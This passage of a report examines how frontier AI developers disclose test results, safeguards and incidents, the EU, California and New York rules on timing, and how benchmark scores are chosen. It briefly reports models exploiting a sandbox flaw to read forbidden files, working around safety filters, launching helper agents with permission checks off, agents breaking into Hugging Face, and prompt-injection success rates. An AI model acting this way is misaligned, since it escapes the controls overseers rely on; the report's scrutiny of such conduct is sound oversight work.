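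Test results could also help an attacker. A list of the steps at which the model succeeded and failed would show an attacker what to use it for and where a human expert was still needed. But an overall score on a broad test gives little help. Anthropic's card has separate sections on tests of designing RNA sequences and of predicting whether altered versions of a virus used in gene therapy will assemble properly. The prompts, laboratory protocols and full transcripts are more dangerous than the scores, and a developer can withhold them and still publish the results.

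McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues proposed a standard for reporting chemical and biological tests of AI models in *STREAM (ChemBio)* (2025), after consulting 23 experts from government, civil society, universities and AI companies. A developer following it explains which threat a test represents, how it built and graded the test, how it got the model's best performance, and how the results led to its conclusion. It also reports how well people do on the same test, because a model's score of 60% would be alarming if virologists averaged 30%, but much less so if first-year students averaged 90%.

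STREAM is a standard for reports, so a developer could meet it by fully describing a bad test, though an expert could then at least see that the test was bad. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Opus 5.5 shows why such detail is useful. According to its executive summary, Opus 5.5 stays below CB-2 partly because it did not improve on several weaknesses that had kept Mythos 5.1 below it. To assess that reasoning, a reader would need to know what the weaknesses were, how Anthropic measured them, and what result would have changed its conclusion.

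### Safeguards and their known failures

In a post on its preparations for Astra, OpenAI outlines its layers of protection against cyberattacks, from trained refusals to later detection of misuse. Publishing this outline does little harm because an attacker could discover most of it by testing the model. A working jailbreak or a copy of the classifiers would be much more useful to an attacker.

Developers are right to keep the details of their filters secret. An attacker with a private copy of a classifier could search for requests it misses, as often as necessary, without the company noticing. Cryptographers usually assume that an enemy knows everything about a system except the secret key, but today's AI filters can't meet that standard. Because the details are secret, outsiders can't work out for themselves how well the filters should perform, which makes it more important for developers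 to publish failure rates.

OpenAI reports that its models' success rate in resisting its automated prompt injection attacks rose from 96.23% with GPT-5.6 Sol to 99.79% with GPT-6 Astra. In 1,000 such attacks, about 38 would have succeeded against the older model and about 2 against the newer one. Human attackers might do better than OpenAI's automated ones, so a customer shouldn't treat the newer model's 0.21% failure rate as the risk in practice.

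Readers also need to know which safeguards were on to interpret a safeguard result. OpenAI tested direct jailbreaks without the filters that ordinary customers face, which should make the results worse than the finished product's. Anthropic's Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 are the same model with different safeguards, and Anthropic states in each section of their card which one it tested.

The report should also cover false alarms. Anthropic discloses that Fable 5.1's filters block some harmless requests and are more likely to trigger than those on Opus 5. A business that knows about this limitation can plan around it, and the disclosure gives an attacker almost no help.

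### Incidents and outside tests

Incidents show how a model behaves when a test or work session goes wrong. While an outside partner was testing Mythos 5.1, the model exploited a weakness in its sandbox to read files it wasn't supposed to reach. Anthropic rated the incident low severity but published it.

Incidents can also change a company's overall judgment of risk. In the same card, Anthropic rates the risk of catastrophic harm from misaligned models as "low rather than very low". It attributes the change to greater uncertainty after recent disclosures about how models behaved in cybersecurity tests. A reader who didn't know about those incidents couldn't tell why the rating had changed.

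A developer may need to delay some details until the victim of an incident has repaired its systems. Reporting also gives companies an incentive to monitor less, because one that monitors its models closely will find more incidents and look worse than one that hardly checks. Disclosing the amount of monitoring along with the number of incidents would help. Anthropic partly does this. It found rare cases of Mythos 5.1 working around safety filters or broken permission checks, and very rare cases of the model starting helper agents with permission checks disabled. Together these cases made up less than 0.01% of the outputs it monitored. A rate just under that would still mean almost 100 cases in a million outputs, so the total matters as well.

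Readers need to know who ran any outside tests, on what terms, and what the tests did not examine. METR's summary for Opus 5.5 (METR, 2026), which also appears in Anthropic's card, gives this information. METR worked under an unpaid agreement and had 10 business days of access through the same kind of interface software developers use. It drafted the summary, Anthropic could review and edit it, and METR approved the final text.

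METR examined whether Opus 5.5 would dramatically speed up AI research at Anthropic, and whether AI had already done so while the company was developing the model. It did not try to verify that the model was below any threshold in Anthropic's policies or to assess its alignment. In the executive summary, Anthropic gives its own determination on AI research and adds that external testing "produced findings consistent with this determination". That may be accurate, but a hurried reader could easily think METR had confirmed the company's rating. METR's own note prevents this misunderstanding if people read it.

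### What the law requires

The EU's AI Act requires developers to give different information to regulators, to companies that build on their models, and to the public. Under Article 53, a developer must keep technical documentation that the AI Office can request, covering the model's architecture and number of weights, its training data, the compute and energy used, and the results of evaluations. Companies that build products on the model get a shorter set of documents, which also covers architecture and size. Open-source developers are exempt from these two duties unless their model poses systemic risk. Developers must also publish a summary of the training data, using a Commission template that includes a list of their main datasets and the web domains from which they collected the most material.

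Developers of models with systemic risk can use the EU's Code of Practice to show that they comply with the AI Act. A company that signs the code's safety chapter sends the AI Office a model report. The report describes the model, its risks and its safeguards, explains why the company considers the remaining risk acceptable, and includes any reports from independent evaluators. The public may see far less, because the company publishes a summary only "if and insofar as necessary" to assess or reduce systemic risks, and may remove commercial secrets and details that would weaken its safeguards if published.

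California's SB 53, in force since January 1, 2026, relies more on publication. Every developer of a frontier model, as the law defines it, must publish a transparency report with basic facts such as the release date, supported languages, intended uses and restrictions. Developers with annual revenue above $500 million must also summarize their assessments of catastrophic risk, the results, the extent of outside evaluators' involvement, and the other steps they took under their safety framework. The law defines a catastrophe as a single incident that causes more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage. A system card can serve as the report if it contains all this information.

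New York's RAISE Act takes effect on January 1, 2027. Lawmakers amended it to follow California's law closely, so a large developer should be able to use much the same document in both states.

| Item | EU AI Act and Code of Practice | California SB 53 | New York RAISE Act |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training compute | AI Office, on request | Not required | Not required |
| Size and architecture | AI Office, on request; companies building on the model | Not required | Not required |
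| Training data | Public summary; more detail for the AI Office | Not required by this law | Not required |
| General capability scores | AI Office, on request | Not required | Not required |
| Dangerous-capability tests | Model report to the AI Office; public summary if necessary | Public summary, from large developers | As in California |
| Safeguards | Model report to the AI Office; public summary if necessary | Public summary of steps under the safety framework | As in California |
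| Incidents | Serious incidents, to the AI Office | Critical safety incidents, to the state's emergency services office | Critical safety incidents, to a state office |
| Outside evaluators | Their reports go to the AI Office | Public summary of how far they took part | As in California |

Neither of the two state laws requires developers to publish training compute, although coverage under both depends on it. An outsider who suspects that a developer has wrongly treated a model as exempt would have to estimate the figure. A separate California law, AB 2013, requires developers of generative AI to publish a high-level summary of their training data.

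The most useful rule in SB 53 may be the one on redactions. A developer may remove material to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security, but it must describe what kind of information it removed and why, as far as it can do so safely. Without that description, a reader can't tell a test the company never ran from one whose result it kept secret. The developer must also keep the full version for five years. The law also forbids materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, and the state's attorney general can seek up to $1 million per violation. This gives companies a reason to be accurate even when outsiders can't check their claims at the time.

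In the Opus 5.5 card, Anthropic keeps its alignment rating for the model at "low" and refers readers to its *Risk Report* (2026) for the full reasoning. Anthropic published that report in August, a month before the model's launch, and redacted parts of it. The report includes sections on the scope of its redactions and on unreleased models.

### How much developers disclose

*The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025) is the third edition of a project that scores AI companies on their openness. For the first edition, in 2023, the team defined 100 indicators, scored ten companies using public information it had gathered, and let the companies contest their scores. In 2024 it asked companies to submit reports instead. Fourteen did, and some disclosed things they had not published before. Being scored seems to have encouraged companies to disclose more, at least for a while.

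The average score fell from 58 out of 100 in 2024 to 40 in 2025. IBM scored 95, while xAI and Midjourney tied for last place with 14. Companies were least open about their training data, their training compute, and how people used their models after release.

Some of the fall probably comes from changes in the index. The team revised its indicators and scored several companies for the first time, including xAI and the Chinese developers Alibaba and DeepSeek, so the two averages cover different companies and different indicators. The index measures whether a company disclosed information, not whether the information was true. Because it covers everything from labor to usage data, a company could score well and still publish little about dangerous capabilities.

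Length is a poor measure of disclosure too, though people use it. Zvi's *GPT 5.5* calls OpenAI's card stingy compared with the "giant doorstops" that Anthropic publishes. Anthropic's card for Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 is more than 200 pages long. A specialist can find a great deal in it, but few customers or legislators will read that far, so what the company puts in its summary matters more than you would expect from the page count.

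### Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra

Anthropic opened the Opus 5.5 card with an executive summary. For GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI published *Safety overview* (2026), a list of seven points that also appears at the front of the full card. Comparing the two summaries is fairer than comparing OpenAI's overview with Anthropic's entire card.

OpenAI's overview doesn't cover compute, size or architecture, and the only specific detail it gives about training data is that its composition was improved. Anthropic is hardly more open about compute, size or architecture. The contents list of its card for Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, published three weeks before Opus 5.5, has a heading for training data and process but none for those three.

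Anthropic's summary covers more dangerous capabilities than OpenAI's overview. It gives a rating for chemical and biological weapons, reports that AI has not caused a sustained doubling in the pace of the company's AI development, and compares the model's cyber skills with those of its predecessors. OpenAI states plainly that Astra reached the Critical level for cybersecurity, which means that with the right tools and access, the model can find unknown flaws in many well-protected systems and develop ways to exploit them without a person guiding each step. But the overview has no rating for biology, chemistry or AI self-improvement, so a reader has to look for those in the full card.

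Both companies admit to some weaknesses. One of OpenAI's seven points is that Astra's reasoning is harder to monitor than its predecessor's. Anthropic reports that Opus 5.5 gave harmless answers to single harmful requests slightly less often than Opus 5, mainly on illegal substances, and did worse in longer conversations about surveillance and influence operations. When Anthropic tested Opus 5.5 as an agent without the usual extra safeguards, it refused malicious requests less often than any other model in the comparison.

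OpenAI's overview does not mention the Hugging Face attack, although the full card says OpenAI tightened its controls because of it. The overview also refers to external jailbreak testing without naming a tester. Anthropic's launch announcement, *Introducing Claude Opus 5.5* (2026), names METR and Frontier Design as outside evaluators.

OpenAI's overview is also short of numbers. It uses "significant" or "significantly" ten times but contains only one numerical comparison, which is that Astra received roughly half as many flags for serious misbehavior as GPT-5.6 Sol in a simulation with more than 54,000 internal programming tasks. Readers can't tell how many flags either model received. Anthropic's publicity has a similar problem. According to Help Net Security, Opus 5.5 tried to get around its assigned limits about 85% less often than Opus 5 or Mythos 5.1 in one evaluation. That could mean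 a fall from 20% of runs to 3%, or from 0.2% to 0.03%, and a customer who plans to leave the model working overnight would want to know which.

OpenAI keeps a dated log of changes to the full card, which is good practice. On September 9 it expanded the alignment section to explain that a lack of observed failures does not show that the model is reliable in other settings. On September 22 it corrected health scores that a misconfigured test had distorted. A sentence in the overview at the front of the card now directs readers to the limits of the alignment tests, including that the model may recognize them as tests. The separate overview page repeats the claim that Astra is better aligned but omits that sentence.

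## When disclosure should come relative to rollout

A promise to publish test results "at launch" doesn't specify a date. OpenAI released GPT-5.6 to selected customers on June 26, 2026, and to everyone else on July 9. Its own staff had the model before either date. A developer could reasonably call more than one of these stages the launch, and its choice determines who gets the model before the results are published.

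### Who gains from each deadline

A disclosure deadline before internal use mainly protects people who never use the model. When OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face in July 2026, one of the models involved was unreleased, so a report due at its release would have come too late to help. But the public can do little with a report on a product it can't buy, and rivals would learn about the model before its release. At this stage, a confidential report to a regulator makes more sense than a public one.

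Setting the disclosure deadline at the start of a limited preview protects the preview customers, who may connect the model to their own systems on the first day. It also gives everyone else time to read the results before the model reaches them, which would have been 13 days for GPT-5.6.

If the report is due only at general availability, customers have it when they choose a product, but outsiders haven't had time to study it. A company can post a 200-page system card at the same time as the model, and thousands of people will be using the model before any outsider has finished reading the card.

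A disclosure deadline some weeks after release gives testers more time. It can also protect the public when a report describes weaknesses that the developer hasn't fixed yet. Until the report comes out, though, users have to take the company's word that the model is safe.

### Triggers and deadlines in law

California's SB 53 uses the second of these deadlines. Under the text in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), a developer must publish its transparency report "before, or concurrently with, deploying a new frontier model". Deploying means making a model available to a third party for use, modification, copying or combination with other software. Preview customers are third parties, so the report is due when the first of them starts using the model. If GPT-5.6 was above the law's computing threshold, OpenAI owed its report by June 26.

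The definition excludes access given "for the primary purpose of developing or evaluating the frontier model". Giving a model to AISI, or to the US government for the 30 days in Trump's executive order, therefore doesn't trigger the disclosure duty. The exclusion is sensible, but a company could try to evade the duty by describing its preview customers as testers and arguing that their feedback was the main purpose. That argument would be hard to defend if the customers were paying for the model and using it for their ordinary work.

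The same deadline applies to a "substantially modified version" of an existing model, but the law leaves it to large developers to explain in their safety frameworks when a modification is big enough. If two companies made similar updates, one might publish a new report and the other might not.

Internal use doesn't trigger a public report, but a large developer must send California's emergency services office a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from that use. The summaries are due every three months, or on another reasonable schedule the developer chooses, and are exempt from public records requests. A model could go from first internal use to public release between two summaries.

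The New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* uses the same trigger and the same definition of deployment. The governor signed the original law on December 19, 2025, and the amendments on March 27, 2026, according to the law firm Wiley's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*. New York's law is stricter in some ways. A developer needs the state's agreement to use a different schedule for its internal-use summaries, and fines for repeat violations can reach $3 million.

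In the EU, by contrast, a company that signs the safety chapter of the *Code of Practice for GPAI* (2025) must give the AI Office its model report "by the time they place a model on the market", meaning the European market. A preview for American organizations only, like Anthropic's early rollout of Claude Mythos 5.1, probably wouldn't count, so the AI Office could receive the report long after the first outside customers received the model.

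The company may also deliver the report up to 15 business days late if the AI Office considers the company to be acting in good faith. In the meantime, the company must supply an interim report explaining why it considers the risks acceptable, how it decided to proceed, and whether the model changes the wider risk landscape. The interim report doesn't have to contain the test results or the outside evaluators' reports, so the regulator may have the company's conclusion without most of the evidence until the full report arrives. The code sets no date for the public summary, and signatories can skip it if the model is about as safe as one already assessed.

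The code's requirements are stricter after release. If a company deliberately changes a model in a way that seriously undermines its earlier risk assessment, it must finish a new assessment and update the report before customers get the change. It must also update the reports on its most capable models at least every six months, with some exceptions. At the current pace of releases, a developer may well have replaced a model before that update is due.

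| Stage | California SB 53 | New York RAISE Act (from 2027) | EU Code of Practice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Internal use | Confidential risk summaries, normally every three months | As in California, but the state must agree to any other schedule | No model report yet |
| Access for evaluators only | No public report | No public report | No model report yet |
| Limited preview for customers | Public report due | Public report due | Report to the AI Office if the preview counts as entering the EU market |
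| General availability | Public report due, if not already published | As in California | Report to the AI Office, or an interim report and up to 15 business days more |
| Updated model | New public report for a substantial modification | As in California | Updated report before a change that undermines the old assessment |
| Serious incident | 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger | 72 hours, or 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger | 2 to 15 days, depending on the harm |

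New York's deadline for reporting a critical incident is 72 hours, much shorter than California's 15 days, but both states define a critical incident narrowly. No injuries have been reported from the break-in at Hugging Face, so it would probably have counted only if the agents had deceived OpenAI to get around its controls, in a way that showed a materially higher risk of catastrophe.

### Gemini 2.5 Pro

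None of these rules was in force during the first half of 2025, when three well-known launches showed what developers did without them.

*Google's violation of the Frontier AI Safety Commitments*, by the campaign group PauseAI, gives a timeline of the Gemini 2.5 Pro release. Google made the model available to everyone for free on March 25, 2025, labeled "Experimental". On April 3, Google's head of product for Gemini said the company hadn't published a model card because it considered the release experimental. A week later, Google said it had tested the model internally, but it didn't answer direct questions from Fortune (2025) about whether American or British government evaluators had received it.

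The card came out on April 16, 22 days after the release, when Google offered what PauseAI considers essentially the same model as a "Preview". The card was six pages long and didn't mention outside testers. On April 28 Google added that there had been outside testers, but didn't name them.

On August 29, 60 UK legislators accused Google DeepMind of "a troubling breach of trust with governments and the public". They wanted Google to define deployment as the moment when the public can use a model, publish safety reports on a set timetable, and name its outside testers and say when they tested. Google replied that it was keeping its commitments and that AISI had tested Gemini 2.5 (Nolan, 2025, *British lawmakers accuse Google DeepMind of 'breach of trust'*). But Google told TIME that it had shared the model with AISI only after the March release.

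The complaint about lateness is weaker than the one about outside testers. At the 2024 Seoul summit, Google promised to assess a model's risks before deploying it but didn't set a date for publishing the assessment. PauseAI itself claims only that Google violated the spirit of that commitment. On outside testers, Google had promised to explain how governments took part, but it wouldn't do so when a reporter asked.

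Today's rules would have closed most of the gap. Calling the model "experimental" wouldn't have helped Google under SB 53, because people were plainly using it. Under the EU code, Google would have had to send the AI Office an interim report in March. Google published its model card 16 business days after the release, one day later than the code allows, and the card was far shorter than the report the code requires.

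### GPT-4.1

OpenAI launched GPT-4.1 on April 14, 2025, in three sizes and only through its interface for software developers (Willison, 2025, *GPT-4.1*). It never published a system card for the model. A spokesperson explained that "GPT-4.1 is not a frontier model" (quoted in AllSides, 2025). Nolan reports that the reasoning was that OpenAI's o3 and o4-mini did better on many benchmarks.

That is a fair reason to skip a new assessment of whether the model could help build a weapon, since OpenAI had stronger models to assess, but not to tell customers nothing about safeguards, because a weaker model can have worse ones. Later that month SplxAI, a company that sells this kind of testing, found GPT-4.1 three times more likely than its predecessor to bypass safeguards and allow intentional misuse, according to CyberScoop. That ratio could mean a small problem or a large one, and OpenAI hadn't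 published a safety report that customers could compare it with.

OpenAI's reason would not by itself exempt a model under SB 53. Whether a model needs a report depends only on the compute used to train it, including later fine-tuning, regardless of how capable it is compared with the best models. The EU code is closer to OpenAI's position, since a company can avoid publishing a summary by showing that a model is similarly safe to one it has already assessed, though it must justify that claim to the AI Office.

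### Grok 4

Elon Musk's company xAI launched Grok 4 on July 9, 2025, according to Promptfoo's *Grok 4 Security Report* (2025). The day before, the Grok chatbot had posted antisemitic remarks and called itself "MechaHitler". Axios' *xAI debuts Grok 4, "smartest AI in the world"* (2025) reports that nobody mentioned the incident in the hour-long launch demonstration, though Musk said separately that Grok had been "too eager to please" and that the company would fix the fault.

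Eight days after launching Grok 4, xAI had still not published a system card, though it claimed to have carried out internal evaluations (Nolan, 2025, *Elon Musk released xAI's Grok 4 without any safety reports*). xAI's *Grok 4 Model Card* (2025) was last updated on August 20, so customers waited between 8 and 42 days for it. Some of them had presumably chosen Grok 4 by then, in the same weeks that xAI was repairing a public failure of the chatbot.

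xAI became more regular after that. xAI's *Grok 4 Fast Model Card* (2025), dated September 19, describes safety tests that the company ran before release. At the end of December, two days before SB 53 took effect, the company updated xAI's *Frontier Artificial Intelligence Framework* (2025), which states that it complies with that law. It's tempting to credit California for the change, but both cards came out before the governor signed the bill on September 29. Public criticism, or the expectation of a law, may have done as much.

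### GPT-6 Astra and other launches of 2026

OpenAI began rolling out GPT-6 Astra on September 3, 2026, and published the system card the same day. The card included AISI's finding that the pre-release model sometimes attacked software outside its task. OpenAI revised the card on September 9 and 22. AISI published its own report on September 28, 25 days after the rollout began.

So customers had a warning from the beginning, but they waited 25 days for AISI's own report, which gave a higher rate of attacks. That was a long delay, a third of the 75 days before the company released its next model, GPT-6.2 Astra.

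| Model | Open to outside users | System card | Outside findings |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro (Google) | March 25, 2025 | April 16, 2025 | No named tester in Google's reports by June 2025 |
| GPT-4.1 (OpenAI) | April 14, 2025 | None | SplxAI, April 2025 |
| Grok 4 (xAI) | July 9, 2025 | By August 20, 2025 | Promptfoo, July 2025 |
| GPT-6 Astra (OpenAI) | September 3, 2026 | September 3, 2026 | AISI, in the card and on September 28, 2026 |
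| Claude Opus 5.5 (Anthropic) | September 22, 2026 | With the launch | METR, in the card |
| GPT-6.2 Astra (OpenAI) | November 17, 2026 | With the launch | AISI, December 1, 2026 |

In the 2026 launches in the table, the companies released the card with the model, before the outside evaluator's full findings were available. These are only three launches by two companies that both publish a good deal about their testing, so they may make the industry look more open than it is. xAI also still publishes cards, and for its *Grok 4.20 Model Card* (April 2026) it reused the refusal test from the Grok 4 card, a set of several thousand harmful requests in six languages. Reusing a test makes it easier to have a card ready on time and to compare models, but it is less useful for detecting new dangers the old test didn't cover.

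Outsiders can supply findings on open-weight models whether or not the developer cooperates, as AISI and the US center did for Moonshot's Kimi K3 in July 2026.

### The case for early disclosure and the case for waiting

The main argument for early disclosure is that people start building on a model as soon as they have it. A hospital that spends a month building a system on a new model, and then learns that the model ignores limits on its task, has to rebuild the system or accept the risk. It could have avoided both if the finding had been published before it started. A developer also has less reason to publish an embarrassing result once sales have started and reporters have moved on.

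Early disclosure should also let outsiders object before rollout. None of the three sets of rules ensures they can, because each allows the company to publish its report at the same time as it releases the model. Outsiders would need at least several days between the two. A limited preview can provide that time if the company publishes the report when the preview starts.

The best argument for waiting to disclose test results is that good tests take time. Apollo Research had three days with GPT-6 Astra, which was too little time to settle much about its alignment. If the results have to be final on launch day, the public gets only what testers could finish by then. Those tests may also cover an earlier version than the one customers use.

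Developers could give testers longer by launching later, but that would turn a rule about publication into a rule about delay. A developer would have to hold back its model while competitors release theirs, and a company that won't accept this will probably shorten the tests instead.

Some findings should also wait until the developer has fixed the flaw they describe. Publishing a reliable way around a model's filters before they are repaired helps attackers more than customers. Security researchers normally give a software maker time to fix a flaw before they describe it in public. The EU code allows a similar delay for independent evaluators who study a model after release. A company's disclosure procedure may hold up their findings for at most 30 business days, or about six weeks, unless a longer delay is exceptionally necessary. The risk of helping attackers justifies withholding the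 details of an unrepaired flaw, but not the fact that a serious one exists, because customers can use that fact to protect themselves.

### An interim report with dated updates

Early and late disclosure are compatible if the developer publishes in stages. It could issue an interim report when the first customers get the model, a full report by a fixed date, and then updates with a log of what changed and why. The EU code already requires something like this, including the log, but developers have to report only to the AI Office. OpenAI's handling of the Astra card comes close to a public version. The card had wrong health scores on the first day, and anyone who saved that version can learn of the error from the log.

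An interim report for the public would need to contain more than the code's version. The conclusion that a model is acceptable is the hardest part for customers to check, so they need the rating for each dangerous capability, the results behind it and the safeguards in place. They also need a list of the tests still under way, with expected dates for the results. Cautious customers could then decide whether to wait. Companies will certainly publish general capability scores first, but those could come later without much harm.

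The danger is that the interim report becomes the only one for a long time. Google said in May 2025 that a more detailed technical report on Gemini 2.5 Pro would follow when the final version was ready, but that report seems to have appeared only in late June, three months after the public got the model. A fixed deadline with a penalty would help, as would the code's condition of good faith, because a regulator can refuse the extension to a company that abused it last time. Staged reports also take staff time, including from some people who would otherwise be testing the model.

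This arrangement suits closed models, because their developers can fix a problem found late for every user. Developers can't fix copies of open weights that people have already downloaded, so the full report should come out before the weights. Neither state law makes this distinction, and both allow a developer to publish the report and the weights at the same time.

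## What makes a benchmark result independent

The most prominent numbers in a launch announcement are usually capability scores from benchmarks, which are fixed sets of tasks with a rule for scoring the answers. In principle, anyone can compare two models by running both on the same benchmark, but a score also depends on choices the tester makes, and the tester is often the company selling the model.

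Companies use the word "independent" loosely. In a footnote to its launch table for GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI writes that it "independently evaluated" Anthropic's Claude models on HealthBench Professional, a healthcare benchmark. In other words, OpenAI tested its competitor's models itself and used its own GPT-5.4 to grade the answers. That may have been a fair test, but it wasn't independent in the sense most readers would assume. Six questions give a more precise picture:

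1. Who wrote the tasks?
2. Who holds the answers?
3. Who ran the test?
4. Who chose the harness and settings?
5. Who paid?
6. Who decided whether to publish?

A result can be independent in some of these ways but not others. The table compares three scores published when Astra launched. ARC Prize is a nonprofit that builds reasoning tests, and XLANG Lab is a research group at the University of Hong Kong.

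| Question | ARC-AGI-3, Standard harness: 62.7% | OSWorld 2.0: 72.6% | Internal hallucination benchmark: 4.2% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tasks | ARC Prize | XLANG Lab | OpenAI |
| Answers | ARC Prize | Public | OpenAI |
| Test run | ARC Prize | OpenAI | OpenAI |
| Harness and settings | ARC Prize | OpenAI | OpenAI |
| Money | ARC Prize, whose donors include AI companies | OpenAI, for the run | OpenAI |
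| Publication | ARC Prize | OpenAI | OpenAI |

### One model, two scores

ARC-AGI-3 consists of small puzzle games without instructions. The player must work out the rules and the goal by trial and error, and the score depends on how few actions the player needs compared with people. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports results from two harnesses on the hidden tasks that the organization uses to test commercial models.

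The Standard harness gives every company's model the same minimal interface. The model can write notes and carry them forward, but it doesn't keep its private reasoning from one move to the next. The Provider Adapter harness uses memory features that OpenAI designed. It preserves the model's reasoning between requests and compresses the earlier part of a long game instead of dropping it.

| Reasoning effort | Standard harness | Provider Adapter harness |
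|---|---|---|
| Maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% |
| Extra high | 59.3% | 98.4% |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% |
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% |

Astra scored higher with the memory features and no reasoning effort than without them at maximum effort. The 99.9% run with the memory features also cost less, at $18,817, than the 62.7% run without them, at $26,098. ARC Prize runs each setting only once, which may partly explain why Astra scored higher at "none" than at "low" reasoning effort on the Standard harness.

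ARC Prize ran both tests on its own hidden tasks, so the two figures differ on only one of the six questions, the choice of harness. The 62.7% measures Astra under the same conditions as its competitors, while the 99.9% measures Astra combined with OpenAI's memory features. TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* reports that the adapter uses documented features that any developer can call, so customers can get the same combination.

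OpenAI had argued for its own harness five weeks earlier in *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026). OpenAI explained that the official harness threw away GPT-5.6 Sol's reasoning after every move, so the model had to figure out the game again each time. The harness also deleted the oldest messages once the history passed 175,000 characters. Keeping the reasoning and compressing the history raised Sol's score on the public games from 13.3% to 38.3%. OpenAI trains and sells its models with those features on, so it considers a test without them unrealistic. ARC Prize answers that a truly general AI should cope with the minimal interface, and that only a shared interface allows comparisons between companies.

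Both positions are reasonable, but OpenAI's launch table mixed scores from different harnesses. It listed Astra's 99.9% beside 7.8% for Sol and 30.2% for Anthropic's Claude Opus 5, both from the Standard harness. OpenAI disclosed in a footnote that Astra had run with OpenAI's harness. A commenter on Hacker News quoted a chart note in which OpenAI estimated that Sol would score around 30% with the same harness.

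Astra beat Sol by 55 points on the Standard harness, and would lead by about 70 on OpenAI's harness if the estimate is right. Mixing the two harnesses gives a lead of 92. Astra is clearly much better than Sol on either harness, but news reports spread the exaggerated 92-point lead, and TNW admits that its own launch coverage did too.

The comparison with Opus 5 is worse, because a different harness could change which model scores higher. Strands Agents, an open-source project for building AI agents, reports that Opus 5 scored 99.95% with its software. This self-reported result presumably comes from the public games, since outsiders can't run ARC Prize's hidden tasks. But it suggests that the harness could account for most of the gap between 30.2% and 99.9%.

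A launch page should therefore give both figures. The 62.7% belongs in any table that includes other companies' models. The 99.9% is useful to someone deciding whether to build on Astra, provided it is labeled as the result for a model with a particular memory system.

### Choosing the best result

Under its launch table, OpenAI states that the scores are "the maximum at any effort". Astra's 99.9% came from high effort, while maximum effort gave 98.6%. That hardly matters here, but reporting the best of several runs inflates scores in general. Suppose a model takes the same test six times, with a true average of *μ* and random variation with a standard deviation of *σ*. If the scores follow a normal distribution, the best of the six will on average be about

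*μ* + 1.27*σ*.

With a standard deviation of two points between runs, the company gains about two and a half points by reporting its best run. Other companies do this too. According to Steel.dev, which tracks AI leaderboards, Google's score of 69.2% for Gemini 4 Argon on OSWorld 2.0 was the best of three runs.

Changing scores after publication creates similar suspicions. *OpenAI quietly boosts some of Astra's evaluation metrics* (Forlini, 2026) compares archived copies of the Astra announcement from launch day. The hallucination rate listed for Astra changed from 4.2% to 2% and back. Claude Fable 5.1's listed score on FrontierMath Tier 4 changed from 87.8% to 78%, then to 83%. OpenAI's table later showed 87.8% again.

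The FrontierMath changes were smaller than they look. To within rounding, every published score matches a whole number of problems out of 41, so each problem is worth about 2.4 points and Fable 5.1's ten-point fall was four problems. Astra's lead over Fable 5.1 in the final table, 40 problems to 36, is also small enough that chance could explain it.

OpenAI told Forlini that most evaluations vary by a few points and that it had made the changes to give its best estimates. Some of the changes favored Anthropic. Anka Reuel and Mike Hardy, researchers at Stanford, were more suspicious, noting that companies can rerun tests under different conditions to get better numbers. They also found that Astra's system card doesn't give the number of items in the hallucination benchmark, so outsiders can't tell whether 4.2% and 2% are meaningfully different. Vincent Sunn Chen of Snorkel AI, a company that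 helps build benchmarks, thought late changes were normal but wanted companies to report what changed in the test whenever they revise a score.

The best-known case of a company choosing a favorable version is Meta's Llama 4, in April 2025. LMArena ranks chatbots by showing people two anonymous answers and asking which they prefer. Meta submitted an experimental version tuned for conversation, which ranked second, but gave developers a different one. According to BusinessGhana's *OpenAI’s o3 AI model scores lower*, Meta admitted publicizing scores from a version that differed from the released model. Forlini reports that Yann LeCun, Meta's former chief AI scientist, later said the company had "fudged" its benchmark results.

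*The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh, Nan and colleagues, 2025), published later that month, found that Meta had privately tested 27 variants on LMArena before releasing Llama 4. A company that tests many variants and publishes only the best result gets an advantage even if all the variants are equally good. By the same calculation as above, the best of 27 would score about two standard deviations above the average. LMArena disputed parts of the paper. LMArena's voters were independent of Meta throughout, so the problem came entirely from letting a company test in private and choose what to publish.

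### What counts as success

Two accurate scores from the same benchmark may measure different things. *OSWorld 2.0* (2026) introduces a set of 108 long office and computer tasks, such as filing an expense claim from messy receipts and emails. A task typically takes a person about 1.6 hours. An agent earns credit at an average of 27 checkpoints per task, and there are two ways to add this up. If *s*ᵢ is the share of credit on task *i*, from 0 to 1, and there are *N* tasks, then

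partial score = 100 × (*s*₁ + *s*₂ + … + *s*_N) / *N*

full-completion score = 100 × (number of tasks with *s*ᵢ = 1) / *N*.

An agent that passed 20 of 27 equally weighted checkpoints on every task would have a partial score of 74% but a full-completion score of zero. The full-completion score would matter more to someone who needed the whole task done, such as filing an expense claim.

OpenAI reported a partial score of 72.6% for Astra, and Claude Opus 4.8's partial score was 54.8%. Opus 4.8 fully completed 20.6% of the tasks, and comparing that figure with Astra's partial score would wrongly suggest that Astra was more than three times as good. Even the two partial scores aren't strictly comparable, since OpenAI used a later version of the benchmark and only the tasks that work offline. *RSIAgent* (2026), which uses the same subset, reports that it contains 82 of the 108 tasks.

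OpenAI labeled all of this correctly in its table. It left out the full-completion score, as it had done for GPT-5.6 Sol, according to Steel.dev's *OSWorld 2.0*. Snorkel AI's *OSWorld 2.0* leaderboard gives Sol 62.72% for partial credit, almost the same as OpenAI's 62.6%, but only 27.34% for full completion. On that leaderboard, agents with partial scores of 68% to 74% fully completed 31% to 39% of tasks, so Astra's full-completion score was probably in the thirties.

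Reporting both partial credit and full completion is easy. *Qwen-CUA* (2026), from Alibaba's Qwen team, reports that its largest model got 53.3% for partial credit and 21.2% for full completion. Epoch AI's *OSWorld 2.0* page charts full completion and includes the partial scores in its downloadable data.

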